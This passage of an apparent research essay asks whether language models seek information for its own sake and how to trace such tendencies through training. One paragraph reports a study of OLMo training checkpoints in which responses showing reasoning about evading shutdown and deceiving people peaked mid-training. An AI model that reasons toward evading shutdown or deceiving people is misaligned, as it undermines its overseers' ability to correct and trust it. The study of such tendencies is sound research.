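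When a model has no task to complete, reading the news can't be instrumental to one. The reading could be intrinsic information-seeking, an imitation of how people spend their free time, or a natural response to having a search tool. When the same models could only write, 84% of their essays were contemplative, so what they did depended heavily on what was available. The trend with capability may partly reflect skill, since weaker models often got confused by the tools and stopped early. The models also didn't have to give anything up to learn what they did. The case for intrinsic seeking would be stronger if a model kept reading when that meant passing up something it otherwise chose.

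### Looking at the training

Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences they found emergent because standard training objectives don't obviously explain them. But they had no versions of the models from before post-training for comparison, and a preference without an obvious source may still come from training. Gerson and Aditya warn that "the model was trained to act this way" is hard to rule out when a behaviour matches a well-known tendency. Asking questions and reading files before editing are both well-known tendencies.

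A better approach is to give the same test to copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Alparslan and colleagues did this with 16 copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose intermediate versions are available, using 76 prompts about behaviour such as evading shutdown and deceiving people. The share of responses expressing such reasoning was 25% after training on examples, rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 12% by the end. Comparing only the first and last copies would have missed the rise. The height of the peak is uncertain because the two language models that judged the responses agreed on only 55% of them at that stage. Alparslan and colleagues also caution that such a response doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding goal.

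Researchers could run the same comparison with missing facts and searches that take extra steps. If the seeking appeared only after training that directly rewarded questions or searches, a trained habit would be the simplest explanation. If it appeared when the reward depended only on task success, as in Schmied and colleagues' button experiment, the model would have learned to seek information because it was useful. That still wouldn't show that the model weighs usefulness now, since a rewarded behaviour can persist where it no longer helps. Researchers would therefore also have to test the same copies with useless information and different goals. Outsiders can do this only with models whose developers release intermediate versions, and those are rarely the most capable models, which matter most for the theory.
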